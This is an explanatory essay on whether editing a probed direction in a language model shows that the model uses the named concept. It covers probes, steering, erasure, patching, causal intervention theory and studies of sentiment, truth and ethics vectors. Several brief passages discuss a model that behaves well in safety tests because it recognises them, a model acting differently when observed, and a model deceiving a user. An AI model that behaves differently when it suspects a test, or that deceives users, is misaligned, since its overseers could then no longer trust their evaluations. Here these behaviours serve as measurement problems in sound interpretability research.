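# Whether the behavioural effects of editing a probed representation reflect the concept being tested

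## Probes, interventions and the question they leave open

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text, such as whether it expresses a positive or a negative opinion, from the numbers inside a neural network as it processes the text. After training a successful probe, researchers often edit the numbers it relies on, let the network finish its computation, and look for a change in behaviour. They do this to find out what information a language model uses, to control what it writes, or sometimes to estimate how it would act under conditions that are hard to set up. Whether a predicted change in behaviour shows that the model uses the property depends on how the researchers found the numbers and on what else the edit changed.

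### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the small version of GPT-2). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The numbers that the layers produce are the model's activations. They change with the input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

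In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer adds to each vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here Attn is the attention step, which brings in information from other tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block that transforms each token's vector separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has added its output. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Later layers can receive what earlier layers added to it, so altering the stream at one layer alters the input to all later layers.

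Much work on probes assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space of vectors. If $u$ is a vector of length one, the dot product $u \cdot h$ is the position of the activation $h$ along $u$. Along a sentiment direction, positive texts would sit at one end and negative texts at the other.

### Training and scoring a probe

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, went looking for such a direction. They generated short film reviews from a template with slots for an adjective and a verb, filled both slots with positive words (incredible, enjoyed) or both with negative ones (horrible, hated), and recorded the residual stream at the adjective. A linear probe turns each recorded activation into a probability that the review is positive:

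$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until $p$ is high for the positive examples and low for the negative ones. The vector $w$ is then the probe's candidate for the sentiment direction.

The usual score for a probe is its accuracy on examples not used in training. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that such a score, 87.8 for example, means little without a comparison. Researchers compare it with the score from always guessing the most common label, or from a probe trained on a randomised copy of the network. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a further check. They assign labels at random, train the same kind of probe on them, and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. A small difference suggests that the probe is memorising its examples. Linear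 probes tend to do well on this check and more complex ones badly, which is one reason linear probes are popular. The other is that a linear probe supplies a direction that researchers can edit.

A simpler recipe needs no training. The difference-of-means vector is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{positive}} - \bar{h}_{\text{negative}}.$$

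In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found that this vector and the probe's weights pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.991 (1 would mean identical directions, and a random direction scored about 0.005). This agreement suggests that both directions were calculated correctly, but it is weaker evidence that they represent sentiment. Both methods used the same reviews, so both could have picked up any other difference between the positive and negative ones.

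### Why decoding does not show use

Nothing in a probe's training refers to what the model does next. The probe could be reading information that the later layers ignore.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested models that had no reason to use the probed property. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and kept only training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy from one of these encoders and 82.9% from a matching encoder trained on the same amount of ordinary data, where guessing gives 50%. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. With random starting vectors, the two scores fell to about 63% and 64%, still above chance. In a synthetic version of the task,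 the researchers inserted an irrelevant letter into half the strings at random, and a probe could also detect whether a string contained it.

The gap also appears in models much larger than those. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight language models text descriptions of engineering sketches and asked which of eight relations, such as parallel or tangent, held between two shapes in a sketch. Probes on the models' activations scored between 0.683 and 0.725 on macro-F1, a measure that weights the eight answers equally and on which uniform guessing gets 0.125. The models' own answers scored between 0.028 and 0.344. Some of that gap may come from the answer format, which compared only the first token of each label, and fine-tuning on 400 labelled pairs substantially raised the scores of the three models tested. Even so, a researcher who saw only the probe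 scores would have badly misjudged the models' answers.

### Three kinds of edit

Researchers responded by intervening on the representations, and Belinkov describes two early attempts with different results. In 2018, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's internal states, and the model did better on examples designed to test verb agreement. They concluded that probes can find features the model uses. Yanai Elazar and colleagues instead removed properties, a method they called amnesic probing (2021), and found that removing a property could have little effect on the model's performance even when the property was easy to decode.

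By then this had become a research programme called causal probing. Canby, Davies and colleagues describe its general form in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). A researcher changes the activation at one layer so that it encodes a different value of the property, or no value. The researcher then feeds the edited activation into the next layer and compares the model's new predictions with its original ones. Most of these edits fall into three families.

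Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v.$$

The size of $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses its direction. Tigges and colleagues started with a glowing film review and added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The model's continuations became steadily more hostile and stayed mostly coherent. The researchers were wary of this result because a large enough $\alpha$ produces activations that the model would never reach on ordinary text, so they relied on the smoothness of the change and on their patching results.

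Erasure edits activations so that a property can no longer be predicted from them. The basic step subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $w$ gives $w \cdot \tilde{h} = 0$, so the original probe now returns the same probability for every text. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so a common procedure is to repeatedly train a new probe and subtract its direction. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of human-labelled sentences from film reviews. A null result would have been harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues note, a model may keep a second copy of the information elsewhere, and its behaviour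 may then survive the removal of a representation it does use.

Patching replaces an activation, or part of one, with its value from a run on another input. To patch along a single direction $u$ of length one, take the activation $h'$ from the second run and swap in only its position on that direction:

$$\tilde{h} = h + (u \cdot h' - u \cdot h)\, u.$$

If $h$ comes from a positive review and $h'$ from a negative one, patching gives the model the positive review's activation with the negative review's sentiment reading. The inserted value is at least one the model produced on a real input, which steering does not guarantee. In Pythia-1.4b, a small open language model, Tigges and colleagues patched along the difference-of-means direction and flipped the predicted sentiment in 81.8% of the template reviews. Patching along a random direction flipped none. On the Treebank, the figures were 17.4%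 and 0.6%.

Interventions of this sort can expose part of the gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, after splitting the model's activations into many separate features. It reports that removing features that the probe weighted but the model did not rely on flipped 6% of outputs, while removing features that mattered to both flipped up to 27%. Removing an equal number of random features flipped 1%.

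### What a successful edit leaves open

In the patching experiment, a change along one direction reversed most of the template verdicts, while a random change did not. Even if we accept this result, it remains unclear whether the verdicts reversed because the change altered the representation of sentiment.

An edit is causally sufficient for a behaviour if making the edit is enough to produce the behaviour. The patch meets this condition, at least for that model and those 81.8% of reviews, and would meet it whatever the direction was called. The content claim is that the edited representation carries the target concept, here sentiment, and that the effect ran through that concept. Inferring the content claim from the effect requires a bridging thesis, behavioural sufficiency, which holds that a predicted behavioural effect is enough to establish the content claim. Experimenters seldom need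 to defend causal sufficiency once they have a clean effect, but behavioural sufficiency is open to doubt.

A vector is named after the labels on the examples used to build it. Averaging over many examples cancels whatever varies independently of the label but keeps whatever varies with it. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares three models' activations on good and bad outcomes of 221 everyday events, each described in eight styles such as formal, casual and child-friendly. One sentiment direction held up well across the styles, but in a typical individual pair it accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference between activations, depending on the model and on how the activations were summarised. The rest of the difference carried recognisable traces of tone and audience. A sentiment vector built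 from casual praise and formal complaints would therefore also include casualness.

For a small edit the problem fits on one line. Write the steering vector as $v = v_c + v_n$, where $v_c$ carries the target concept and $v_n$ carries a nuisance, a distinct property that is correlated with the concept in the data. If $M(h)$ is the measured behaviour, then

$$M(h + \alpha v) - M(h) \approx \alpha\, \nabla M \cdot v_c + \alpha\, \nabla M \cdot v_n.$$

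The experiment measures the combined effect of the concept being tested and anything else the edited direction encodes, but the claim about content concerns only the concept's effect. Comparison with a random direction does not separate the two, because a random direction contains very little of either. It rules out only the possibility that any edit of that size would have had the same effect. Davies and Khakzar (2024) make the corresponding point about erasure in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*: if removing property A and removing property B have the same effect on behaviour, that effect cannot show which one was responsible.

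*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a vector whose effect did not match the concept used to build it. The vector, built for the model Gemma-3-4B from the contrast between correct and wrong answers, favoured correct answers on questions where the model already leaned towards them. Where the model leaned towards the wrong answer, the same vector with the same sign favoured the wrong answer. The paper proposes that the vector boosts whichever answer is ahead. Tests limited to questions the model tended to get right would have shown exactly the effect expected of a vector for correctness.

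The sentiment direction may still be correctly named, and some of the evidence for this does not come from steering or patching. In a phrase like "don't doubt it", the word "doubt" reads as negative in GPT-2's first layer and as positive by the tenth. The difference-of-means reading flipped in this way in 89% of 27 such examples. A direction that only tracked which words are present would be unlikely to produce this flip, but one that tracked another property of the phrase's meaning, such as approval, could. Evidence of this kind would be unnecessary if behavioural sufficiency were true.

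### Control and measurement

How much this matters depends on what the edit is for. Barez and colleagues distinguish between steering to control behaviour and steering as a causal test of what a representation does. A developer who wants politer output can judge a politeness vector by the output. If the vector works through a correlate of politeness, it may fail on new inputs or have side effects, but the developer can test for those failures because they also appear in the output. To control behaviour, the developer therefore needs to know only the sum in the formula.

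When researchers edit a representation to measure a model's disposition, the accuracy of the measurement depends on what else the edit changes. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts in a safety test, and researchers worry that it behaves well because it recognises the test. They subtract a vector for "this is a test" and the rate rises to 10%. If the vector carries only that recognition, 10% is a reasonable estimate of the rate when the model does not suspect a test. If the vector also carries some of the model's general tendency to refuse, part of the rise comes from weakened refusals, and the rate when the model does not suspect a test might still be 2%. The researchers cannot tell these cases apart from the outputs, which look the same in both. They also cannot check their estimate against the true rate, because they had no direct way to observe it, which is why they used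 the vector.

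## The argument from a behavioural effect to a concept

Researchers who edit a probed direction and get the behaviour they expected usually conclude that the model uses the concept. With C standing for the concept, the full reasoning is:

1. The probe tracks C.
2. The edit changes the model's representation of C.
3. The edit changes nothing else that affects the behaviour.
4. The behaviour changes as C predicts.
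5. Therefore, the model uses C to produce the behaviour.

Anyone who accepts the first four lines will find it hard to reject the fifth, but the experiment directly measures only the change in behaviour. Behavioural sufficiency lets this one measurement substitute for direct evidence of the claims about the probe and the edit, which can be false even when the behaviour changes exactly as predicted.

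### What the probe tracks

An old theory holds that representing something is a matter of carrying information about it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) illustrates this with smoke, which carries information about fire, and a thermometer, which carries information about temperature. If this is right, a successful probe is good evidence of representation. The paper cites a model of the board game Othello, where probes could read the state of the board from the model's activations with an error rate of only 1.7%.

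However, a thermometer in a sealed tank of gas also carries information about pressure. Probes have the same problem whenever two properties go together in the training data, which is nearly always the case for some concepts. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses the case of truth. Training a truth probe requires statements that are clearly true or clearly false. The clearly true ones also tend to be easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners, so a probe that separates the two groups could be reading any of these properties.

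The two philosophers had earlier examined truth probes built by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, whose data contained statements like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, adding negated statements cut the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences. Negations are easy to add once someone has thought of them, but other properties that coincide with truth will be harder to remove.

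A vector's label does not always determine which way it points. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* describes vectors that were all computed by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones. In a shared plot, the vectors from questions where the model gave more probability to the correct answer pointed in nearly the opposite direction to those from questions where it gave more to the wrong one.

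### What the edit has to leave alone

Suppose the probe does track C. The edit must then change C without changing anything else that matters to the behaviour. The philosopher James Woodward set out what such a change requires in 2003. If X is the suspected cause and Y the effect, a manipulation I is an intervention on X with respect to Y when:

- I causes X;
- I acts as a switch for the other causes of X, so that X depends on I alone;
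- every causal path from I to Y goes through X;
- I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts along a path that does not go through X.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the underlying idea as a "surgical" change in X, meaning that if Y changes at all, it does so only because X did. Giving patients a useless drug can fail this requirement, because they may recover faster from expecting to recover rather than from the drug itself. The independence condition deals with a different mistake. If an experimenter checks the air pressure and sets a barometer's dial by hand to match, the dial will still predict storms, although it does not cause them.

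In a steering experiment, I is the added vector, X is the model's representation of the concept and Y is the behaviour. Steering only partly cuts X off from its usual causes, because the text still determines the activation that the vector shifts. Patching along a direction comes closer because it replaces the old value. The difference matters little if the researcher applies the same α to every text, but adjusting α after reading each text would repeat the barometer mistake.

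Steering by adding $\alpha v$ to the activation changes the probe's score by $\alpha\, w \cdot v$ regardless of the text, but the later layers need not treat the result as a higher or lower value of the concept. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports a better check, using vectors for mathematical concepts. The model wrote a text while steered, then read it again without steering, and the researchers measured how strongly each concept registered on the second reading.

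With a moderate edit and prompts that were not about any concept, 48 of 53 vectors moved their own concept in the intended direction in the larger of two models, and 36 did so in the smaller one. On texts about a narrower concept, the vector for the broader concept above it still moved the broader concept more than it moved the others on average, but that concept's median rank among all 136 was between 17th and 48th, so many others moved further. When the researchers subtracted the same vectors strongly, the readings for every concept went up, including the one they were trying to reduce. Closely related concepts rose by 25 to 143 standard deviations, and the subtracted concept ranked in the 60s.

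Even a moderate edit may affect the behaviour in more than one way. Following Richard Scheines, Baumgartner and Gebharter call an intervention fat-handed if it influences its ultimate effect along two or more causal paths (*Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, 2016). A steering vector that carries both the concept and a nuisance is fat-handed if both affect the behaviour. It is worse if only the nuisance does, because then none of the effect comes through the concept, as with the useless drug.

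Baumgartner and Gebharter discuss mechanisms such as the folding of a Mimosa's leaves, which consists of changes in pressure and tissue inside certain cells. Nobody can make the leaves fold without changing these cells. Manipulation would therefore produce the same correlations whether the cell changes are part of the folding or a touch separately causes both. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest continuing to look for a cause of the folding that doesn't change the cells. Finding one would count against the view that the cell changes are part of the folding, and repeated failure would support it.

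The same search makes sense for steering vectors. If researchers find an edit that changes a model's representation of sentiment without changing its representation of approval, then approval was a separate property mixed into the original vector. If every attempt fails, approval may be part of what the model represents as sentiment rather than a nuisance.

### A worked example with two variables

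Suppose a model's activation has two components, $h = (t, n)$, where $t$ is the target concept and $n$ is a nuisance. Each is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and in the researcher's data they agree 90% of the time. The later layers output $3n$, which does not depend on $t$.

Among the examples with $t = +1$, the average value of $n$ is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$. The average activation is therefore $(1, 0.8)$ for these examples and $(-1, -0.8)$ for the rest, which gives a difference-of-means vector of

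$$v = (1, 0.8) - (-1, -0.8) = (2, 1.6).$$

Steering along half of this vector, $(1, 0.8)$, with strength $\alpha$ changes the output by

$$3(n + 0.8\alpha) - 3n = 2.4\alpha.$$

The output moves by 2.4 per unit, and all of it comes through $n$.

A researcher who did not know the formula for the output would have good reasons to trust this vector. As a probe, it makes no mistakes. Its score, $t + 0.8n$, is 1.8 or 0.2 when $t$ is positive and $-0.2$ or $-1.8$ when $t$ is negative, so its sign matches that of $t$ even in the 10% of cases where $t$ and $n$ disagree. The vector would also move the output more than a random vector of the same length, which in 768 dimensions would typically move it by about 0.14 per unit.

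The size of the effect also matches the natural gap between the two groups. Examples with $t = +1$ have an average output of 2.4 and the others have an average of $-2.4$, a gap of 4.8, and adding the full vector $(2, 1.6)$ raises the output by $3 \times 1.6 = 4.8$. This match would occur whichever component is responsible, so it is not evidence for the label. Whenever the output is a linear function of the activation, adding the difference between two groups' average activations shifts the output by the difference between their average outputs.

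If the researcher balances the data so that $n$ is equally often $+1$ and $-1$ at each value of $t$, the nuisance averages out. The vector becomes $(2, 0)$, and steering along it has no effect. If $t$ and $n$ agree with probability $p$, steering along half the difference of means moves the output by $3(2p - 1)$ per unit, which is 2.4 at 90% agreement, 0.6 at 60% and zero at 50%. Balancing would preserve a real effect. If the output were $3t$, steering would move it by 3 per unit both before and after balancing. Balancing works this well because the example has only one nuisance and the researcher knows what it is.

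### Harding's criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned requirements like these into tests that researchers can run on language models. She proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
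- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A successful probe shows that a representation carries information about a property. Showing that the model uses this information requires an edit that makes probes for the property less certain, leaves probes for other properties almost unchanged, and makes the model worse at its task in an expected way. Harding wants the edit to reduce certainty in every plausible probe for the property, because nobody knows which probe most resembles what the later layers do.

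Harding's main example shows why the other probes matter. A model filling the gap in "The man with the children [MASK] at us" correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Researchers edit the activation to remove information about grammatical number, and the model becomes undecided between the two verbs, as they predicted. But suppose the edit also damaged the model's representation of which words depend on which. The model might then no longer identify the verb's subject, even though it still represents "man" as singular and "children" as plural. Balanced data would not necessarily prevent this because, as she points out, the same activations can carry two properties that are uncorrelated in the data, and an edit aimed at one can damage the other.

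Harding's phrase "in an expected way" came from a referee's example. Before the edit, a model completes "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the edit removes grammatical number, the split should move to about 50–50. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, its performance may fall, but it still gets the number right. Harding takes such unexpected damage as a sign that the edit interfered with some other property. Predicting only that the output will get worse or change is therefore too weak to support the conclusion.

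No one can train a probe for every other property, so Harding suggests controlling for those that appear in plausible rival explanations, keeping the edit small, and checking how much random edits of the same size disturb the other probes. She accepts that real experiments will only approximate her conditions, so they support a claim about representation to varying degrees.

The misrepresentation criterion leads to a demanding test. If a model wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because it treats "waltzes" as a verb, correcting that label inside the model should make it more likely to accept the sentence. Disturbing the model in a general way can easily make it worse, but is much less likely to repair the specific mistakes identified by a hypothesis. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops misrepresentation from its conditions for representation, arguing that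 representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. Even if this is right about the definition, the repair test still provides useful evidence about what an edit changed.

### Conditions for belief

If a model represents some statements as true and acts accordingly, it has something like beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for this, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Coherence requires it to be consistent across rewordings and logical combinations, so a model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false. Uniformity requires one method of reading the representation to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Use requires the model to draw on the representation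 as an agent draws on its beliefs.

A steering effect bears mainly on the last of these conditions. A vector could change a model's answers about cities without changing its answers about numbers. The other conditions are also too weak to identify belief alone. Collin Burns and colleagues searched for truth using little more than coherence, but the property "believed by most Westerners" is also roughly coherent. Their method also proved fragile when Herrmann and Levinstein tested it.

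Use is harder to test for belief than for grammar. Changing a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular should make "is" more likely than "are", and few would dispute that prediction. For belief, the two philosophers imagine a model advising someone who wants to stay dry in the rain. An edit pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella. That is the right prediction if the model is trying to help. A model trying to deceive the user would also do better with true beliefs, but it would give quite different advice. The phrase "as C predicts" therefore relies on an unstated assumption about the model's goals, and a researcher who is wrong about those goals may count the wrong behaviour as a success.

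### Explanations with equal causal power

Suppose a direction passes every available test for truth, but every statement in the tests is either true and accepted by scientists or false and rejected by them. Truth and scientific acceptance then predict the same effect $E$ from the same edit. If $C$ and $R$ are the two hypotheses about what the direction carries, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid R)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(R)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(R)}.$$

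The effect may be excellent evidence that the direction matters, but it gives no reason to favour one of the two candidate concepts over the other. Repeating the experiment on more statements of the same kind does not help. The researcher needs statements to which the two concepts apply differently, or a second direction built for the rival concept, to compare how well each concept explains the effect.

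Harding allows that if two properties occur together in training and no edit can change one without the other, there may be no fact of the matter about which of them the model represents. In that case it would be a mistake to name the direction after either property, because the direction would carry something less specific than both.

The direction with the largest behavioural effect may not be the one that best represents the concept. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares two kinds of vector, both made by summing the average outputs of selected attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Function vectors use the heads that contribute most causally to a task, while concept vectors use a different selection. The researchers gave a model prompts with three examples of one concept followed by two of English–French translation, and used each kind of vector to try to steer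 it back to the first concept. Function vectors had the stronger effect, but the effect of concept vectors was more stable when the vectors came from prompts in another format, such as French or multiple choice. This is a reason to prefer concept vectors when looking for a representation of the concept that does not depend on the prompt's format.

The lack of an effect is not decisive either. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examined five families of factual concepts at a middle layer of the model Gemma-2-2B. All five scored above 0.7 on a measure of whether the concept was present and zero on a measure of whether it was aligned with the model's output, and steering had no effect. According to the paper, a steering vector works through its effect on the output vocabulary, so a concept can be in the activations at a layer where adding its vector does not influence the next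 word.

### Belief, acceptance and context

A probe meant to detect belief may instead detect acceptance, and a list of true and false statements is unlikely to separate the two. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, take this distinction from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer might accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Acceptances guide behaviour, can occur across many subjects and have to be reasonably consistent with one another, so they can satisfy much the same conditions as beliefs. However, beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances depend on what is at stake. A probe trained on labels of true and false cannot distinguish them. Steering with the probe's direction cannot either,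 because a model that starts acting as if a claim were true may have come to believe the claim or only to accept it.

Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should first study behaviour across many contexts, then use what they find to guide the search inside the model. They propose varying the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use and the earlier conversation it can see. They cite precedents from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish alter their electric fields to avoid jamming one another, and scientists had mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, the scientists realised that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied narrower signals themselves, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

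In this form, the argument is a stronger objection to relying on one experiment than to editing itself. Researchers could make the same edit when the stakes are low and when they are high, or with and without strong contrary evidence in the prompt, and see whether the effect varies as belief or as acceptance would. Friedman and Duede call designing suitable data for a probe "a research task in itself", but they don't say it is impossible. They acknowledge that studying behaviour also has a limitation, because a model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models partly because they doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs.

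### If a concept is its role

Defenders of behavioural sufficiency can reply that behaviour is part of having a concept, whereas these objections treat it as only a symptom. According to conceptual role semantics, one of the theories that Harding hopes to accommodate, the content of a representation depends on its functional role within the system. On this view, a direction that does what a representation of sentiment does is a representation of sentiment.

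This may well be the right theory of content, but a state's role includes more than one effect. It also includes what causes the state, how it combines with other states and what it leads to in different settings. Steering leaves out the usual cause, because the researcher inserts the vector that the text would normally produce. In the two-variable example, a researcher applying the theory would check the cases where $t$ and $n$ disagree and find that the output always follows $n$. Researchers can therefore use the theory to discover that the label is wrong, but not to infer the label from the rise of 2.4. Psychology had a similar dispute. Davies and Khakzar recall that behaviourism lost ground in the 1960s because stimulus and response could not account for abilities such as working memory.

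Some accounts of belief attribute beliefs based on an agent's preferences or overall conduct, without appealing to internal representations. These accounts might justify saying that a model believes something. But they don't support the content claim, which is about a particular direction inside the model, because they don't require any particular direction to carry the belief.

The reply also makes it less informative to say that a model wrote a hostile review because it represented sentiment as negative. If writing hostile reviews is part of what it is to represent sentiment as negative, the supposed cause includes some of its effect. The same kind of overlap made the Mimosa's leaves so hard to intervene on.

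### If the aim is control

The other reply is that a cause can be used to change its effect, whatever anyone calls the cause. As with the politeness vector, this is largely right for inputs on which a developer has already tested the edit. Even on those inputs, the wrong label has disadvantages. In the two-variable example, the vector $(1, 0.8)$ has length about 1.28, so it raises the output by about 1.87 per unit of length, while a vector along $n$ would raise it by 3. The vector $(1, 0.8)$ also changes $t$ for no benefit, which could matter if another of the model's tasks depends on $t$.

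The harm can be much greater on inputs that the developer has not tested. A developer who trusted the label on the correctness vector from *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* would use the vector to raise accuracy. On the questions where the model most needed correcting, the vector would push the model further towards the wrong answer. Tests could reveal this, but developers choose their tests partly by what they think a vector represents.

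## Directions that carry more than the named concept

A difference-of-means vector includes everything that consistently differs between its two sets of examples, not only the concept it is named after. For many steering vectors, the two sets come from a pair of instructions. For example, a researcher might ask a model to answer moral questions as a Kantian would, ask again with a neutral instruction, and average the difference in activations. Only the first instruction asks for an ethical theory, so the vector would also include the effect of being asked for any theory, not just Kantianism.

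In *The Balloon Effect* (2026), telling a model that it loves something, hates it or merely thinks about it often shifted the model's internal state in similar directions, with cosines between 0.81 and 0.89. Across six kinds of output, including numbers and computer code, between 77% and 95% of the reproducible shift did not depend on the particular trait. A vector named after loving something would therefore largely reflect that the instructions had drawn attention to it.

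A direction can also reflect the wording of the instructions used to compute it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of describing ordinary use, added each pair to the same tasks, and calculated a "this is an evaluation" direction from each of the 36 combinations. Directions from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. With different wordings, the cosine fell to 0.37, and only 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all wordings. A researcher who used one wording and checked the direction on new tasks would have found it extremely reliable, because the wording stayed the same.

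### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested whether steering a model with a vector for an ethical theory makes it follow that theory. They used Kantian deontology, in which the rightness of an act depends on the rule the person is acting on, and act utilitarianism, in which it depends on how much welfare the act brings about. A Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend, so they often differ in their reasons rather than their decisions.

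Their competing-target test compares the Kantian vector with a utilitarian vector built the same way. Both should contain the general request to apply a theory, so any difference between their effects should come from the theories. A random vector contains no such request, so comparing the Kantian vector with it cannot separate the effect of the theory from the effect of the request.

Xu and Sun tested three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. They took 64 published moral situations and recorded each model's activations at layer 20 under a neutral instruction and under instructions that named and defined one of the theories. They turned the differences into vectors in three ways, using the average difference, the main direction of variation among the differences, and the weights of a probe. They then added the vectors at two strengths while the models responded to eight new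 situations.

A larger language model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every answer for both theories. For each theory, it gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for using the theory's standard, applying it to the situation, and basing the conclusion on it. The score is the total divided by six. An answer earned no points for merely naming a theory or agreeing with its verdict.

Write $Y_K(v_U)$ for the Kantian score of an answer given under the utilitarian vector, and similarly for the other combinations. The specificity of the pair is

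$$\overline{\mathrm{Spec}} = \tfrac12\Big[\big(Y_K(v_K) - Y_K(v_U)\big) + \big(Y_U(v_U) - Y_U(v_K)\big)\Big],$$

averaged over situations. If both vectors raise the Kantian score by 0.3, that increase contributes nothing. Xu and Sun set the smallest useful specificity at 1/12, which is half a point on one of the three criteria. Failing to find a significant difference would not have shown that the vectors were equivalent, since a small experiment can easily miss one. They therefore asked whether the upper confidence limit on the specificity fell below 1/12.

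Ordinary prompting served as a positive control, to show that the models could tell the theories apart and that the scoring could detect the difference. Asking for one theory raised its score and lowered the other's. The same measure ranged from 0.74 to 0.98 for prompting, depending on the model and the instruction.

The vectors changed both scores similarly. In all three models, every combination of method and strength fell below 1/12, and the highest upper limit was 0.05. Xu and Sun repeated the test on 24 more situations with the stronger average-difference vectors. Over all 32 situations, the upper limits were 0.035 or lower.

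In one situation, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo chose to follow the policy, and its reasons scored 0.83 on both theories. When instructed to reason as a Kantian, it appealed to universal laws and to not treating the student as a means, and it scored 1.00 on the Kantian theory and 0.00 on the other. Steering with either vector left both scores at 0.83 and changed only a few phrases of the original answer.

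Part of this result does not depend on the scoring. At the higher strength, the two vectors produced exactly the same answer in 5% of cases in Llama, 8% in OLMo and 31% in Qwen. But most of the identical answers in Qwen also matched the unsteered answer, so the vectors may have been too weak in that model. Even the higher strength was at most half the average shift that the instructions themselves caused at that layer.

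Xu and Sun therefore tried larger edits. At layer 20, the only pairs to reach 1/12 were in OLMo. One reached 0.12 at its natural size, and the other reached 0.14 at twice its natural size, where the answers were noticeably worse. In both pairs, the utilitarian vector lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian vector lowered it further. A pair at layer 26 of Llama also reached 0.09, through the Kantian vector alone. All three fall far short of the separation that an instruction achieves.

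A second evaluator, Claude Opus 4.6, checked a subset of the answers and put them in the same categories, but the two evaluators' ratings of how Kantian an answer was correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.34). They also sometimes disagreed about whether the vectors had raised or lowered the utilitarian score. The evidence that the two vectors have similar effects is therefore stronger than the evidence for the direction of those effects.

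### Shared and specific parts

Any two vectors can be written as

$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d,$$

where $s = (v_K + v_U)/2$ is the part they share and $d = (v_K - v_U)/2$ is the part that distinguishes them. Suppose both vectors have length $r$ and the cosine between them is $c$, so that $v_K \cdot v_U = r^2 c$. Then

$$\lVert d \rVert^2 = \frac{r^2 + r^2 - 2r^2c}{4} = r^2\,\frac{1-c}{2}, \qquad \frac{\lVert d \rVert}{r} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}.$$

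The same calculation with a plus sign gives $\lVert s \rVert^2 = r^2(1+c)/2$. Since the two vectors have equal length, $s$ and $d$ are at right angles, and their squared lengths add up to $r^2$.

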